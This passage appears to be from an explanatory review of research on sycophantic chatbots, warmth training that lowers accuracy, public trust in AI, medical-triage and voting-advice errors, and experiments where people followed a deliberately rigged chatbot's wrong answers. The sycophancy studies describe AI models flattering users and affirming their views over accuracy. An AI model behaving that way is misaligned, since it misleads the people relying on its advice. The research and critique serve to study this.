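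All of these effects are differences between approval and disapproval, so part of each may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The live chats also had no standard for judging who was right. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues explained that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may really have been in the right, in which case the confidence they gained from the affirming model was justified. For the imagined conflicts, the only standard is the verdict of a Reddit forum.

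### Three weeks of agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral comparison and followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. All three versions had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

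People who used the agreeable version of the chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and more strongly intended to follow its advice. They were no more certain of their own views. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

By most measures, participants still preferred advice from friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. These effects are small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

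In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with an agreeable AI, people did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than after one with a neutral AI. This suggests that disapproval in the comparison group may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found. But the two teams asked different questions, so their results do not contradict each other.

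The researchers also let 500 people try all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable version. They were more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to call it the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version more often said that theirs was the most objective. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who saw only one kind of reply often mistook agreement for objectivity. Comparing several replies may make it easier to notice when one is simply agreeing.

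### Training a model to be warmer

A factual answer is easier to mark as right or wrong than an affirming reply about a friendship. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style and told it to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five models further on the rewritten replies.

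The warmer models made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. Error rates were originally between 4% and 35%, and rose by an average of 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of increases, 10 to 30 points.

The gap also depended on what else the user wrote. When users expressed sadness along with a question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model, and it was 11 points when they stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Training for warmth therefore reduced accuracy most when users were sad, which is also when they might well look for a warm chatbot.

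Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth training hardly changed scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and inconsistent.

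A reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), argues that the training conversations may have caused the loss of accuracy, and that the warm model should be compared with one trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. The cold version weakens this objection, because it was trained on the same conversations and lost little accuracy. But a cold, direct style might itself improve accuracy and so hide damage from the conversations. A comparison with unchanged tone would show how much of the gap comes from warmth.

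Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that users may rarely share their feelings when asking a factual question. But they trained their models on ordinary conversations, which are less intimate than those a companion app might use.

### The case for comfort

The best argument for an assistant that people feel comfortable with is that it may help those who would otherwise ask nobody. For example, a man may be too ashamed to tell his friends that a trip was optional. If he tells a chatbot, he may get better advice because he has included the most important fact. The argument holds only if comfort leads people to seek help they would otherwise have gone without, the help does them good, and warmth reduces accuracy only slightly.

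The first assumption has some support. The three-week study cites surveys in which many young people said it was easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist, and Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that users disclose more to AI than to people. Neither finding shows how many of these people would otherwise have had no help. Comfort may also draw people away from help they already have. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 592 people, those who had talked to an agreeable AI felt less need to discuss the matter further and expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Both effects were small.

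The evidence for the second assumption is weaker. After three weeks, people who used the agreeable version had no better emotional well-being than those who used the neutral or challenging ones. The researchers paid members of the general public to take part, so the result does not rule out a benefit for people too ashamed to talk to anyone.

If warmth does bring in more people, it could be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with a health worry, 400 would ask a plain chatbot that is right 85% of the time, and 600 would ask a warm one that is right 77.6% of the time, a drop close to the average in the training study. The plain chatbot would give 340 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the warm one would give about 466 right and 134 wrong. The warm chatbot is better overall if a wrong answer does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That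 may be true of advice about sleep, but probably not of advice about chest pain. In either case, the 400 people who would have asked the plain chatbot are worse off with the warm one because its answers are less accurate.

It is still unclear whether training can avoid the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they did not test this. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made models both warmer and safer, which shows that a warmer model need not comply more with harmful requests. However, the models' scores on a general-knowledge test still fell modestly.

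A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user, at least in a single reply, since Cheng and colleagues wrote replies that were warm but disapproving. The man's chatbot could kindly tell him that he owes his friend an apology, but he might find that reply less comforting. In the three-week study, all three versions had the same instructions about tone, and people still felt most understood by the one that agreed with them.

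## Willingness to rely on AI for important decisions

A person may enjoy talking to a chatbot but not want to rely on it for important decisions. A decision's importance depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. Relying on a chatbot is also riskier when the user cannot reverse the decision, or cannot check the answer before acting on it.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Reversible? | Can the user check? |
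|---|---|---|---|
| Which film to watch tonight | A dull evening | Yes | Yes, by watching it |
| When voter registration closes | A lost vote | Not for that election | Yes, on an official website |
| Whether a sudden, severe headache is an emergency | Possibly death | No | Only with a doctor, if there is time |
| Whether to move to another city for a job | Years of income or happiness | Partly | No, since nobody sees how staying would have turned out |

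How much of the decision the user gives away also matters. A woman with the headache might ask only for information, such as what causes sudden headaches, and decide for herself what to do. She might ask for advice on whether to go to hospital and weigh the reply against how she feels. Or she might hand over the decision by resolving to do whatever the chatbot recommends. She could type the same question in the last two cases, so a reader could not tell from the chat log alone whether she had kept the decision.

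### What people say in surveys

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports what 3,488 adults told Pew about health in June. In the table, "health users" are people who use chatbots for at least one of the eight health reasons Pew listed.

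| Question | Group and month | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you ever use an AI chatbot? | All adults, February | 49% yes |
| Do you use one "to get medical advice"? | All adults, February | 20% yes |
| For any of eight health reasons? | All adults, June | 34% yes |
| "To figure out what's causing symptoms"? | All adults, June | 25% yes |
| "To help decide whether to go to a doctor"? | All adults, June | 15% yes |
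| How helpful is the health information? | Health users, June | 47% extremely or very, 48% somewhat, 5% not too or not at all |
| How comfortable would you be sharing personal health information with a chatbot? | Health users, June | 29% extremely or very, 42% somewhat, 26% not too or not at all |

Question wording probably explains most of the rise in reported health use from 20% to 34% in four months, because overall chatbot use barely changed (49% to 51%). Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a lab result may not think of that as getting medical advice.

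The survey question about whether to go to a doctor comes closest to an important decision. A poll by the health research organisation KFF, which *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, gives a similar figure. In that poll, 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Neither survey shows what people did with the answer.

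In a Pew survey from October 2025, described in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, 85% of US adults got health information at least sometimes from healthcare providers and 22% from chatbots. Surveys outside the United States, such as the global survey that Everett and colleagues cite, more often measure general trust in AI, so they do not show which decisions people would trust it with.

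In July 2026, a survey led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults who should decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of them had used at least one major AI tool. But for each decision, fewer than one in ten would leave it to an unsupervised AI, and between 45% and 54% wanted AI kept out altogether. Some would accept a smaller role for AI, with 34% willing to let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole.

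In all of these cases, an institution makes a decision about somebody else. A prisoner cannot ignore a parole decision the way the woman with the headache can ignore a chatbot. A person could therefore oppose AI in parole hearings and still let ChatGPT decide whether she goes to hospital. The Rutgers figures do not show how many people would do that, but they fit with Pew's finding that people want more influence over how others use AI on them. In the June results from Pew Research Center (2026), 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their healthcare, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

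The Rutgers figure for AI use is much higher than Pew's partly because Rutgers counted anyone who had ever tried a major AI tool. Rutgers also surveyed online volunteers and weighted the sample to match the population, while Pew recruits its panel at random. Online volunteers may be more at ease with new technology than other people.

### Why use can rise while trust stays low

In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used AI rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72%, but confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%. Even among daily users, 48% described themselves as worried about AI.

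Trusting a chatbot's answers is different from trusting the company that developed it or expecting AI to be good for society. In Pew's February survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 16% who expected a positive one. About six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about themselves, 58% said chatbots helped how informed they were, and only 10% said chatbots hurt it. A person can trust a chatbot to explain a lab result correctly while distrusting its developer with the data and fearing for other people's jobs.

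People may also use a chatbot they distrust because the alternatives are slow, expensive or embarrassing. In Pew's June survey, 28% of all adults used chatbots to get health information quickly, 22% because it cost little or nothing, and 18% for matters they were uncomfortable talking about. People may also have no choice at work, since 31% of employed adults told Rutgers that their job required them to use AI.

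However, the people with the fewest alternatives are not the heaviest users. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 28% of lower-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. Much of that gap is probably because lower-income adults use chatbots less in general (41% compared with 66% in February).

A third explanation is that people need little trust to ask a question because they check the answers. The evidence for this is weak. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it, so at least 18 acted on a chatbot's advice without checking it against another source.

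With only 63 chatbot users, either share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower in the wider population. Both shares were lower for chatbots than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower rate of following as caution, but people who were just curious would also have had less to follow and less reason to check.

Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. Of the adults who do not use them, 45% gave "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a major reason, though more cited lack of interest (60%) or concern about their personal information (54%).

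### Results on symptoms and voting rules

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people decide better with a chatbot, which attitudes alone cannot show. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reports a preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

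The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
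| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The first drop, from the model alone to the model in conversation, suggests that participants left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. Some participants limited what the model could suggest by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress might be causing the symptoms.

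The second drop happened after the model gave a useful answer. In nearly half of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, and perhaps more, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition. This looks like underreliance, but participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

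People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Across the whole trial, people chose correctly 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Simply following the models' advice would not have been safe. Even when the models were given the full scenario, their advice was the best course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, and it could change with small differences in wording. For example, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

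The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now more than two years old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues doubted that this alone would help, because so much information was lost between the model and the user. The participants also had to imagine their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully and read the answer more carefully, or might panic and do neither.

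*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of the problem the "preformulation gap". Most medical tests of LLMs start with a case that somebody has already put into words, but patients have to work out for themselves what to mention. A chatbot could help them by asking the right questions.

There is some evidence that AI can help patients prepare to see a doctor. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gathers a patient's medical background and helps them prepare questions. In a trial with 802 American adults, clinicians who did not know which system they were judging rated the agent above a plain chatbot that used the same language model, and patients also favoured it in their own reports. The researchers all work for Google, and the patients were preparing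 to see a doctor rather than deciding whether to see one.

Two other trials are closer to the decision that Bean and colleagues studied. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a Huazhong University of Science and Technology trial that finished in July 2025, compared AI with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is testing an interface designed to help people describe their symptoms fully and interpret the advice correctly.

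A newer product made serious mistakes even when researchers wrote the descriptions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians, varying the circumstances to produce 960 responses. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *CARE-Bench* reports that the tool also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

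According to Daily Briefing (2026), OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use, because people can ask follow-up questions and add context. A reply by other researchers, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), also attributes part of the measured failure to the test's setup. The objection is reasonable, but follow-up questions help only if users supply the missing facts, and many of Bean and colleagues' participants did not. Added context can also mislead. In borderline cases, the tool's recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned relatives or friends who played down the symptoms.

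Chatbots also make errors on questions with simple, published answers. In November 2026 the American broadcaster NPR reported on a study of seven chatbots before the midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report, adds that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT's one time in ten, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

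A user who trusted all chatbots equally would therefore trust one too much and perhaps another too little. Voting rules are worth checking on an official website, because it takes only a minute and a missed vote can't be cast after the election.

### What people lose by refusing good help

Refusing a chatbot's help is not always underreliance. Someone who searched the internet about a headache in 2024 instead of asking a language model probably lost nothing, since the control group in Bean and colleagues' study did at least as well as the people using models.

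People with some training may lose much more by refusing to use AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

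The trial measured how much access to the model helped, not how often people rejected its advice. People sometimes reject correct advice, as the physicians using CORA did. The students probably gained more than the general public because they knew which symptoms mattered and could recognise a plausible diagnosis. If so, the people who most need medical help are often the least able to get it from a chatbot, and telling them to trust AI more would do little unless the chatbot also got better at questioning them.

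Over-cautious refusals are also hard to notice. If the woman with the headache ignores a correct warning, she may recover anyway and conclude that the chatbot was alarmist, or she may die without learning that it was right.

### Choices with no agreed answer

Some important decisions, such as whether to move to another city for a job, have no answer that anyone can look up, unlike medical questions such as whether a headache is an emergency, on which doctors can agree. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask chatbots such questions. They classed a request as "oracle" use if the user asked the model to make the judgement for them, by interpreting someone's behaviour, deciding what was right, choosing an action or writing a personal message. For example, "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is an oracle request, but asking what might make the criticism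 fair or unfair is not.

In a preregistered experiment, 520 people discussed a relationship or work decision they were unsure about. All of them talked to a language model, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was another participant. Of those who thought they were talking to an AI, 65.4% made at least one oracle request, compared with 51.2% of those who thought they were talking to a person.

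People may ask an AI for verdicts more readily because they think it is more objective, or because they feel less awkward asking it. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the label, because the model in the second group also had instructions to behave like a human participant and so wrote different replies. The difference already appeared in people's second message (16.9% compared with 7.9%), when they had seen only one reply, but that reply could still have influenced them.

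Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages from the chat histories of 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Among personal questions, the odds that a message was an oracle request rose by about 35% to 40% a year for the same person. Oracle requests stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for fewer ghostwritten messages.

Participants were poor judges of their own habits. Asking the AI to decide was the most common kind of personal request in their histories but ranked third in their own accounts, and just 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of request. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which people say they would not let AI make decisions, since respondents may be thinking of a formal handover and not counting the casual questions they type.

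A person who makes an oracle request may not follow the answer. The histories rarely record what the person did next, and "Should I take the job?" may be a quicker way to start than asking for a list of considerations. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips in which people's reactions to the result revealed what they already wanted. Similarly, a woman who asks a chatbot whether to move and feels disappointed when it says no has learned something about what she wants without handing over the decision.

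When no answer can be marked wrong, one way to define overreliance is by the person's own standard. After seeing an analysis of their histories, 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. By that standard, nearly half were overrelying. However, the analysis had described oracle use as "Tell me what to think or do", and this unflattering wording may have influenced their answers.

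Another possible test is whether the advice depends on anything that matters to the decision. Suppose a chatbot recommends moving when the woman's question sounds eager and staying when it sounds reluctant. Its advice then reflects her own mood, and she would be wrong to treat it as a second opinion even if she turned out to be happy in the new city. She can check for this by asking the question both ways in separate conversations. This check catches sycophancy, but a chatbot could pass it and still give everyone the same conventional advice.

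More broadly, the researchers worry that people who often hand over such choices will get worse at making them. They did not measure this, and some people may benefit from settling a choice they would otherwise agonise over for weeks. One participant relied on AI most for the highest-stakes decisions, asking it to decide "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life" and preferring to work things out alone once life had calmed down.

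## Following wrong advice: mistake or reasonable delegation?

Following a chatbot's wrong answer can be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable for a driver to follow her satellite navigation to a closed road. Her choice is sensible if the navigation usually finds a better route than she would and she had no easy way of knowing about the closure. A chatbot user is overrelying only if she could have done better, which depends on how often the chatbot is right, how well she would do alone and how much effort a check would take.

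Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to show that people defer to AI far too readily, but in both, the researchers made the AI err much more often than chatbots usually do.

### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles. The puzzles came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

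Participants could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. It behaved normally on any other subject.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The paper's abstract gives these differences as 25 points up and 15 points down, although the second is 14.3. Both chatbot averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total.

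Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Confidence did not fall significantly among people whose chatbot was wrong more often.

News reports and the paper give two different rates for how often people followed wrong answers. The rate was 79.8% in the first experiment and 73.2% across all the experiments, counting only the puzzles on which the participant opened the chat. The combined rate is lower partly because it includes people who earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants followed 57.9% of the wrong answers.

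If we also count the puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot, participants in the first experiment followed wrong advice on about 42 of every 100 puzzles where it was available. Even this figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make unaided. Participants made only about 14 more mistakes per 100 such puzzles than people without a chatbot.

### Surrender and offloading

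Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about the whole. A shopper is offloading when she adds up prices on a calculator while deciding what she can afford, but surrendering when she buys what a chatbot recommends without another thought.

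The experiments could not measure how hard people thought. The researchers counted following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and finding the right one as offloading. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer and found it convincing would count as surrendering, while someone who copied a right answer without reading it would not appear in either count. The 73.2% is a good measure of how often participants followed wrong advice, but weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking.

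People with more general trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so (plausible range 1.8 to 6.7). However, the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so the measure may partly reflect how helpful the chatbot had just seemed rather than people's trust beforehand. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

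Time pressure lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people deferred to the chatbot. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy on puzzles with a chatbot from 51.9% to 38.9%. People followed 74.6% of the chatbot's wrong answers without the limit and 72.3% with it. But people with the limit who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one.

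Incentives and feedback together had a larger effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Because the money and the feedback were always given together, it is unclear which of them helped.

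### Questions the AI could not answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that their AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, so language models tend to invent them. Participants could always decline to answer.

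The most striking results come from different experiments:

| | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" or left the answer blank | 44% | 3% | Second experiment |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% | Last three experiments, no money at stake |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | Third experiment, no money at stake |

Without AI, people said "I don't know" 17% to 44% of the time, depending on the experiment, but with AI the rate was only 1% to 6% when no money was at stake. It was just as low in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

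Answering more questions explains only part of the loss of accuracy. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, people without AI answered 68% of the questions and got about 41% of those right. People with AI answered 98% and got about 11% of those right. Some of them must have accepted the AI's wrong answer in place of a right one they already had or could have worked out.

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the fourth experiment, these incentives reduced the average number of questions on which participants consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%, and the share answered "I don't know" rose from 2% to 8%. At the published rates, participants would still have lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared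 with about 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose an unreliable model to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Their design shows that following the AI hurt participants' performance, but not that participants were unreasonable to expect good answers, because they did not know which model they were using or how badly it did on these questions. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right on five, though all failed the hardest. A participant used to chatbots like those had some reason to expect a right answer.

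Given that expectation, it made sense to answer. Someone who gains as much from a right answer as they lose from a wrong one should answer whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong, and people with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average. Their error was in how confident they were. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

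Both sets of experiments seem to conflict with Berger and colleagues' finding that people take too little advice. One likely reason is that in most studies of advice, people commit to an answer before they see the adviser's, and then tend to defend it. In these experiments, they could ask the AI before thinking about the question. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw as recommending that people who want to protect a skill form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it.

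### The case for deferring

The argument for following a chatbot without checking is that it is usually right about the kind of question being asked, that checking takes time and effort, and that the user cannot tell from reading an answer whether it is wrong. She would therefore get more answers right, with less work, by accepting them all than by trying to pick out the bad ones.

Whether the chatbot is usually right depends on the task. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing models that ChatGPT used in 2025, shows that between 4.8% and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, depending on the model. But on financial questions, major AI models failed to give a correct answer 57% of the time, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026).

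A high success rate can also be less useful than it sounds. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* tested whether ChatGPT could judge more than 700 research hypotheses as true or false. It was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the 2025 score is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

Checking does take effort, but the amount varies greatly, from a minute for a voting deadline to hours for a translated contract.

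The assumption that users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has some support. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. When people are this poor at telling them apart and the chatbot is more accurate than they are, most of their attempts to overrule it will do harm. But the third experiment shows that people can learn to do better, at least when they receive payment and feedback on their answers.

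The conclusion is about accuracy, and accuracy treats a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know". In practice it is often much worse. If a right answer brings a benefit B and a wrong one causes a harm H, while not acting costs nothing, then acting on the answer is worthwhile only when

probability that the answer is right > H / (B + H)

If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, acting on a chatbot's answer without checking it is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold rises to 90%, and a chatbot that is right 80% of the time is not reliable enough to act on unchecked. Even then, accepting its answers may be the best way to score well in a quiz.

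Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be reasonable, since deferring to "a statistically superior system may be adaptive or even optimal". They worry that people may not notice when or why they have deferred.

### How often the AI has to be right

The results of the first experiment make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be before access to it helps. If p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, then, in percentage points,

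average change in accuracy = 25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

The gains and losses cancel out when 25p = 15(1 − p), which gives p = 37.5%. If people keep using the chatbot in the same way, access to it helps on average when it is right more than 37.5% of the time. The unrounded figures give a threshold of 36%.

The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so it was above this threshold. People with access to it supposedly surrendered their reasoning, yet they solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people without it.

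However, the threshold depends on how well people would do alone. It can be calculated for any group as

(accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) / (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
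| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People given a bonus and feedback resisted wrong answers better, but they were also much better at solving puzzles alone, so they had less to gain from right answers and more to lose from wrong ones. A chatbot that was right half the time gave them no benefit. The last two thresholds are rough because each person in the third experiment attempted only one puzzle without help.

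Someone who copies every answer from a chatbot gains accuracy only if the chatbot is right more often than they would be alone. An expert should therefore demand more accuracy from a chatbot than a beginner should, even on the same question.

The 37.5% figure does not carry over to other tasks. In these puzzles, people often gave the same wrong answers as the chatbot without its help, so the losses from following it were small. A chatbot that made mistakes people would never have made themselves could do more harm each time. People would probably also behave differently with a chatbot that had nearly always been right before, and might consult it more often and question it less.

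### Laboratory errors and ordinary errors

These experiments had far higher error rates than ordinary chatbot use. The chatbot in the puzzles was wrong about half the time by design, and the one in the film questions was wrong nearly every time. In ordinary use, OpenAI found a major incorrect claim in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o, the model Shaw and Nave rigged, and in 4.8% of those from GPT-5 Thinking, though both models are now old. The comparison is not exact, because a long response can contain one bad claim and still answer the question.

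The formula predicts that people would gain 23 points over working alone if they had a chatbot that was right 95% of the time and used it as participants did in the first experiment. They would gain 49 points if they copied every answer. Most of the difference would come from not consulting the chatbot, since participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. With an assistant that accurate, people would lose more correct answers through underreliance than through overreliance.

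When errors are rarer, users may be less likely to catch each one. Anthropic's paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, after approving many routine ones. Similarly, users of a very accurate chatbot could lose the habit of looking for mistakes. This would not cancel the gain in average accuracy, since even someone who copied every answer would be wrong only 5% of the time. But average accuracy does not reflect how serious the errors are, such as the difference between a wrong film title and a wrong dose of medicine.

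### When to check

Users can check some answers and trust others. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the loss it would cause, is greater than the effort of checking. A traveller might reasonably trust a chatbot about which of two cafés is nearer to her hotel but check its answer about whether she needs a visa, because an error about the visa could cause a much greater loss.

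| | Nearer café | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a check catches the error | 90% | 95% |
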